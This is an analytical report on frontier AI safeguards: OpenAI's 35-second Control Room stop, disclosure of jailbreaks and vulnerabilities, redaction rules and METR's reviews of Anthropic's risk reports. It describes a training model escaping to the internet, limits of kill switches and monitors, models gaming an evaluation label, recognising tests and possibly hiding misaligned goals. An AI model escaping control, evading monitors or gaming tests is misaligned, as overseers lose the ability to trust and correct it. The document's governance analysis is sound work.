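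Control Room doesn't rely on the research job's own code to carry out its commands. This is an improvement, because researchers write many different kinds of job and change them often. Raj reports that if Control Room breaks down, every request for model output fails. An outage would therefore interrupt research instead of leaving dangerous jobs running, which is preferable for models like Astra.

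The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* makes this distinction and adds that OpenAI hasn't released independent test results. Using OpenAI's figures from September and its 30-minute rule, the slowest acceptable response would be:

15 minutes to flag + 30 minutes to decide + 35 seconds to stop ≈ 46 minutes

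Control Room accounts for about 1% of that time. Removing the human decision in clear cases saves more. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. With this automatic stop, an escape like the one in September would last about 16 minutes, nearly all of it spent on detection.

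Automatic stops also mean that each false alarm interrupts a training run that may be using thousands of expensive processors. If that happened often, staff would be tempted to make the monitors less sensitive. According to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't published how many jobs Control Room has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms.

Control Room also stops only the model, so the research job's own process may keep running. If an agent had already written and launched an attack program, cutting off the agent might not stop the program. OpenAI would need the network barrier to contain it.

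### When to reopen a decision about a released model

A safeguards report depends on facts that can change after the model is released. Different parts of OpenAI's framework contain rules for several such changes.

| What changes | What it may invalidate | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a new jailbreak | The evidence that safeguards work | Check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient |
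| Better scaffolds or prompting methods appear | The finding that the model is below a threshold | Monitor such advances and reassess the evaluations as needed |
| OpenAI adds a major feature, allows fine-tuning or releases the weights | The list of ways harm could happen | Apply the framework again if the old reports no longer reasonably fit |
| An update makes the model unexpectedly more capable | The capabilities report | Treat the update as a new deployment |

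An incident can invalidate any part of the case. It might reveal a route to harm that nobody had listed, or a safeguard that works only in tests.

Better elicitation is the easiest of these changes to overlook, because the model stays the same. A developer might correctly find that a model can't complete a long attack with the tools available in March. By September, someone may have published software that lets the same model divide the work among dozens of helper agents. OpenAI's framework sets no date for retesting a released model, so the company has to notice that the tools have improved and decide that the improvement matters.

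The framework also sets no deadline for reviewing safeguards that have stopped working. The invented estimate of residual risk, in which safeguards cut the added risk from 0.1 severe attacks a year to 0.005, shows why speed matters. Suppose a public jailbreak then removes all protection for a month:

0.1 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.008 attacks

The jailbreak would add as much risk in about 18 days as the developer had accepted for the whole year. A developer that takes 30 days to correct a failure, the limit Anthropic set itself in its ASL-3 report, would exceed the year's accepted risk before it finished.

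The developer of a hosted model can respond to a problem before fully understanding it. It can suspend the affected capability, limit it to vetted users, or withdraw the model until a fix is ready. It can't do any of this once it has published the model's weights, so before publishing them it has to account for any jailbreaks and improvements in tools that may come later.

OpenAI has described one case in which it reopened a decision after people had started using a model, although the users were its own employees. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained for very long tasks, and that the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and improved the model's alignment. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave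 users more control over the model before restoring limited access.

OpenAI treats this case as support for releasing models gradually and learning from their use. The case supports starting with a small group, since the failures reached few people and staff could withdraw the model quickly. But gradual release relies on the first failures being mild enough to learn from. The first failure of a model that can break into hardened systems by itself might be severe, so the developer needs strong containment and a working way to stop the model before even a small group of employees uses it.

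## Publishing the reasoning without helping attackers

Outsiders can't judge a safeguards report's claim that residual risk is low without seeing the evidence for it, but some of that evidence would help attackers. For example, if OpenAI published every jailbreak its testers had found in Astra, researchers could check whether the fixes worked, but criminals could use the same list to look for variants that the fixes missed.

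Developers can publish part of a report, because its contents differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker and for how long.

| Content | Who benefits from knowing it | What an attacker gains | How long the danger lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Experts who might notice a missing route to harm | Ideas, which are mostly familiar in cyber but may be new in biology | Years, if the idea is new |
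| Aggregate test results | Customers, regulators and other developers | A rough idea of which model is easiest to misuse | Until the next model or safeguard update |
| Kinds of safeguard | Researchers, and customers whose work might trigger them | A list of obstacles to plan around | As long as the developer uses them |
| Classifier cut-offs | Auditors who check how many attacks the developer misses to avoid false alarms | A score to stay just below | Until the developer changes the cut-off |
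| Working jailbreaks | Researchers repeating a test, and developers of similar models | Immediate help with prohibited work | Until every affected developer has fixed them |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | The software's maintainers | A way into other people's computers | Until users install a fix, which can take years |

Information doesn't always have to be published to reach the people who need it. A browser's maintainers must know exactly which flaw Astra found, but OpenAI can tell them privately. A result such as "staff stopped 95 of 100 simulated campaigns" is mainly for the public, and it would hardly change how a criminal plans an attack.

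Whether a threat model is safe to publish depends on the field. Any security professional could have listed OpenAI's three catastrophic cyber scenarios, such as a worm that attacks widely used software. For biology, OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and showed them only to selected outsiders. A document that explains which pathogen an attacker might choose and which steps are hardest could serve as a plan for an attack.

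Descriptions of safeguards usually reveal less to attackers than they seem to. Anthropic has published long lists of the cyber requests that the classifiers on its Fable 5 model should block, such as exploit development, and those they should allow, such as the analysis of system logs. An attacker might disguise a request as log analysis, but could have discovered by trial and error that log analysis is allowed. Honest customers can use the lists to plan their work. Anthropic also disclosed that it had widened the "safety margin", the band of mostly harmless requests it blocks as a precaution, but didn't give a numerical cut-off.

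Test results are more sensitive when they compare companies. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, ran the same attacks on four frontier models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that its testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models and none in the two strongest. A ranking like this can show criminals which company to try first. It also puts pressure on the companies with the weakest safeguards and shows how OpenAI's safeguards compare with those of other companies, which OpenAI's comparisons of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol can't show.

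### Why a secure system should survive publication of its design

Secrecy has a poor reputation in computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew how it worked, as long as the key remained secret. Attackers usually learn a design eventually, from a former employee or by studying the product, and replacing it may take an organisation years rather than the minutes it needs to replace a leaked key.

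Publication also lets people who don't share the designer's blind spots look for flaws. The US government chose its current encryption standard, AES, through a public competition in which rival teams tried to break one another's designs. More than 20 years later, nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

Some of an AI developer's safeguards still work when attackers know about them. OpenAI could announce that Daybreak users need hardware security keys, and a thief who knew the rule still wouldn't have a key. Disclosing that it encrypts Astra's weights wouldn't make them easier to steal either.

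Refusals and classifiers have no secret key, and nobody can yet prove that a safeguard trained on examples will block every harmful request, however it is worded. These safeguards protect partly by making attackers search for a long time for a wording that gets through, and knowing the design shortens that search. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has to try 10,000 rewordings to find one that a classifier misses, and the developer bans an account after 20 blocked requests. The attacker would need 500 accounts, but with a stolen copy of the classifier they could run the whole search on their own computer without losing any. Knowing only the score at which the classifier blocks a request, say 0.8, would help much less, because the attacker can't see how the classifier scores each request.

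OpenAI's testing suggests that inside knowledge helps people find jailbreaks. Many of its internal red-teamers could read Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's safeguard policies, which customers can't see. OpenAI says this gave them "a significant advantage in identifying weaknesses", and they found new jailbreaks, while the less informed outside firms found no serious ones. The internal search also used a lot of computing power, so inside knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

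Secrecy of this kind becomes less effective as attackers probe the model and employees change jobs. A developer that relies on it should therefore say so in the safeguards report, and test its safeguards both against attackers who know the design and against attackers who don't. It could safely publish both results. If informed attackers succeeded in 30% of simulated campaigns and uninformed ones in 5%, outsiders would know that much of the protection depended on secrecy.

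### Publishing after a fix

Software companies have an established practice, *coordinated disclosure*, for handling information that is dangerous only for a while. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws that maintainers don't yet know about, normally allows 90 days and then publishes even if the maintainers have done nothing. The deadline prevents a company from using secrecy to delay an embarrassing repair.

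OpenAI followed the first part of this procedure with the flaws Astra found in a browser and an operating system. It had Astra write reports and patches, and sent the findings to the maintainers. It withheld the products' names, their exact configurations and how the exploits worked, because some systems might still be unpatched. It gave no date for publishing these details.

Waiting has a cost, since criminals may find the same flaw in the meantime. If they have a 0.5% chance of finding it each day, then:

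chance of rediscovery in 14 days = 1 − 0.995^14 ≈ 7%

chance of rediscovery in 90 days = 1 − 0.995^90 ≈ 36%

If a capable hacking model raised the daily chance to 2%, the chance over 90 days would be about 84%. The daily rates are invented. Developers who report flaws found by AI therefore have reason to press for fast repairs, but publishing a flaw before it is fixed would reveal it to every attacker at once.

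In one way, coordinated disclosure should suit jailbreaks better than ordinary software flaws, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for everyone at once, while users may take months to install a browser update. In practice, jailbreak reporting is less developed. Adam Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, explains that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, update safeguards on their own timetable and don't guarantee any action. Gleave leads FAR.AI and has personal contacts at many developers, so an unknown researcher probably fares worse. He and his co-authors found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

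A jailbreak for one company's model may also work on another's. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help a company fix a weakness before criminals try it on that company's model, but the exchange is private, so the public learns nothing from it about anyone's safeguards.

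### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic has published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it hopes will give developers and governments consistent terms for discussing jailbreaks. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the last. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled the scale on CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

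An assessor adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

A public jailbreak gets the highest score on the last question, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero. Publishing a jailbreak raises its rating, so the reporter and the developer both have a reason to delay publication until it is fixed.

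A jailbreak's rating can fall over time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's abilities and rates CJS-0.

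The draft lets assessors raise the calculated level but not lower it. They still choose the four scores, though, and a developer rating its own jailbreaks could choose low ones. Even so, if each developer used this common scale to publish the number of jailbreaks found at each level and the time it took to fix them, outsiders could track the quality of its safeguards without seeing a working prompt.

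### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI published its case for Astra at several levels of detail. Two days before the release, it announced the Critical rating and described the main safeguards. On the day of release, it issued a safety overview with seven main points and a long system card. One section of the card summarizes the internal safeguards report, leaving out details OpenAI considered unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help attackers.

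| Part of the case | Published | Summarised | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways harm could happen | Three catastrophic cyber scenarios | The approach to biological threats | The biological scenarios |
| Capability | Test scores, and the hours Astra took to break into its targets | The experts' work | Names of the targets, their configurations and the exploits |
| Safeguards | Their kinds, and some gaps in monitoring | Limits on help that could serve attack or defence | Exact thresholds for action against accounts |
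| Tests of safeguards | Refusal rates and honeypot results | Red-teaming by four unnamed firms | The jailbreaks that OpenAI found |
| Residual risk | The conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient | Remaining weaknesses, in words | Any estimate of the probability of severe harm |

OpenAI disclosed several weaknesses, including that the misalignment monitor doesn't cover Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of the ways other companies' software can use the model. OpenAI says this is because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. Customers choosing between interfaces need to know about this gap.

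It also explained why it was retiring a test of protein binding. The model was supposed to pick out working designs without knowing how many there were, but some versions of the model in training inferred the number from a label containing "single_true". Publishing this flaw can help other evaluators avoid the same mistake without helping attackers.

The card also includes AISI's caveats about its own findings. AISI ran out of time to test how easily people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from the data AISI received through the ordinary user interface. AISI warned that this could undermine monitoring if it also happened in normal use. Without these details, a reader might have taken AISI's involvement as an endorsement of Astra's monitoring.

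A reader of the card can reasonably conclude that Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, that it refuses many more of the jailbreaks OpenAI tried, and that OpenAI knows of ways its monitoring could fail. But the card doesn't give enough detail for the reader to repeat the attack on the browser, check whether the list of routes to harm is complete, or work out how likely a capable group is to get past all the safeguards over a whole campaign.

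Some of these limits are temporary. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and users have had time to update, OpenAI could name the browser and let other experts assess how well defended it was. A detailed biological scenario will probably never be safe to publish.

Protecting the public is a weaker reason for withholding an estimate of residual risk. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that OpenAI expects, say, 5% of capable groups to get past its safeguards, but outsiders would learn a great deal. OpenAI may have other understandable reasons for not publishing an estimate, such as not having one or worrying that critics and courts would treat a rough guess as a promise.

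Readers also have to notice when a document changes. On 9 September, OpenAI removed a chart comparing how often models reason about the way they will be graded or monitored, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. It recorded the removal in the card's change log and added examples of the reasoning. The log is good practice, but someone who hadn't saved the original couldn't use it to see what the chart had shown.

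### What the rules let a developer leave out

The Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI broad discretion over what to publish. Its transparency section lets OpenAI redact or summarize its disclosures "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" leave room for other reasons. The section doesn't require OpenAI to mark or explain each omission.

California's frontier AI act is stricter about redactions. Developers may redact the documents they are required to publish only when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information removed and justify the removal, as far as those same concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators could later compare it with the published version.

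These rules have less effect on a document that is already short. When large developers release a new frontier model, the act requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, not the full assessments. A developer can leave a weak argument out of a summary without redacting anything. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The act exempts these summaries from public records requests, so officials can see material that the public can't.

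The EU code of practice separates the two audiences more clearly. Companies that sign it give the European Commission's AI Office a full model report, normally by the time they release the model. They may redact it only where national security law requires. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection keeps companies from picking the most flattering examples.

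The company publishes a summary of the report only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, but ordinary readers have to trust it to do so.

The full reports can also become outdated. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to update a model report covered by the EU's AI Act if something has materially undermined the reasons for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, it will decide every six months whether an update is needed. It won't consider one necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed since the last update, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The first promise is more important than the six-month review because a jailbreak can defeat a model's safeguards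 even if its abilities haven't changed.

### Reviewers who see the unredacted report

An outside organization can read the full report in confidence and publish its verdict. METR has done this for Anthropic several times, starting with a pilot report on *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, and answers to follow-up questions, such as whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it.

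METR concluded that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. It considered their scope, the reasons given for them, how the company's interests weighed against the public's, and whether the hidden material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redacted material included details of how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations.

METR objected to one omission from the public version, Anthropic's reasons for ruling out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had shared an estimate of the increase in computing used for training. The number remained secret, but readers then knew that an outsider had seen it.

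The review also improved the argument. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others. In May 2026, METR published both an original and an updated review of a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the update.

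In these reviews METR checked Anthropic's argument instead of building its own. It went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information than in earlier evaluations. METR tested internal models, could read their chains of thought, and wrote a private report for each company. METR says the companies had no editorial control over the public report, but they could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in it. A company could therefore have weakened a finding by refusing to let METR publish the evidence for it.

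Government institutes can do similar work and may also handle classified information, which matters most for nuclear and some biological threats. Their verdicts can be useful even without the dangerous details. For example, outsiders learned something important about GPT-5.5's safeguards from AISI's six-hour figure without being given the jailbreak.

Confidential review also has weaknesses. The company usually decides whether to invite the reviewer, readers have to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, and the review takes time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's August report covers events only up to 15 July, and that a month now seems like a long time. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first announcing that it might be Critical, so a report with the same delay could have missed the whole decision. Mowshowitz also points out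 that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't, and thinks it should request one next time.

### Whether redactions hide weak reasoning

A developer that decides which parts of its safeguards report are too dangerous to publish can also hide parts that are merely embarrassing. Suppose a report contains the claim that vetted customers are very unlikely to misuse a model, followed by a blacked-out paragraph. The public can't tell whether that paragraph describes a method for detecting corrupt employees, which would be useless if employees knew about it, or is just one sentence stating that the sales team trusts these customers.

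The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made five redactions and marked each with a footnote, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. But it judged that disclosing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, and the passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

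Most of the weak reasoning METR found was in the public text. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to work alone was a small survey of its own employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR was also unsure about the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because a model may recognise when it is being tested. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

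Some important facts weren't in the report. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also told METR privately that an automated scan for bad incentives in its training tasks had failed on 4% of them, and that a basic human check of those tasks had found nothing more worrying than in the other tasks.

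Neither omission was marked with a black bar, and readers know about them only because METR published them. METR didn't assess whether the report should have included each piece of information that Anthropic had shared privately. Rules that cover only redactions would miss omissions like these, so a reviewer also needs to ask what the authors know that isn't in the report.

These findings are reassuring about Anthropic's redactions, but Anthropic invited the scrutiny. They also concern sabotage by the model, where most of the redacted material was commercially sensitive. A safeguards report on cyber misuse would contain jailbreaks, thresholds and unpatched flaws, so the developer would have more good reasons to redact it, and the redactions could more easily hide a bad argument. OpenAI shared its biological scenarios for Astra with trusted outsiders, but it has not announced that any of its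 four embedded assessors will read the full safeguards report and publish a verdict on it.
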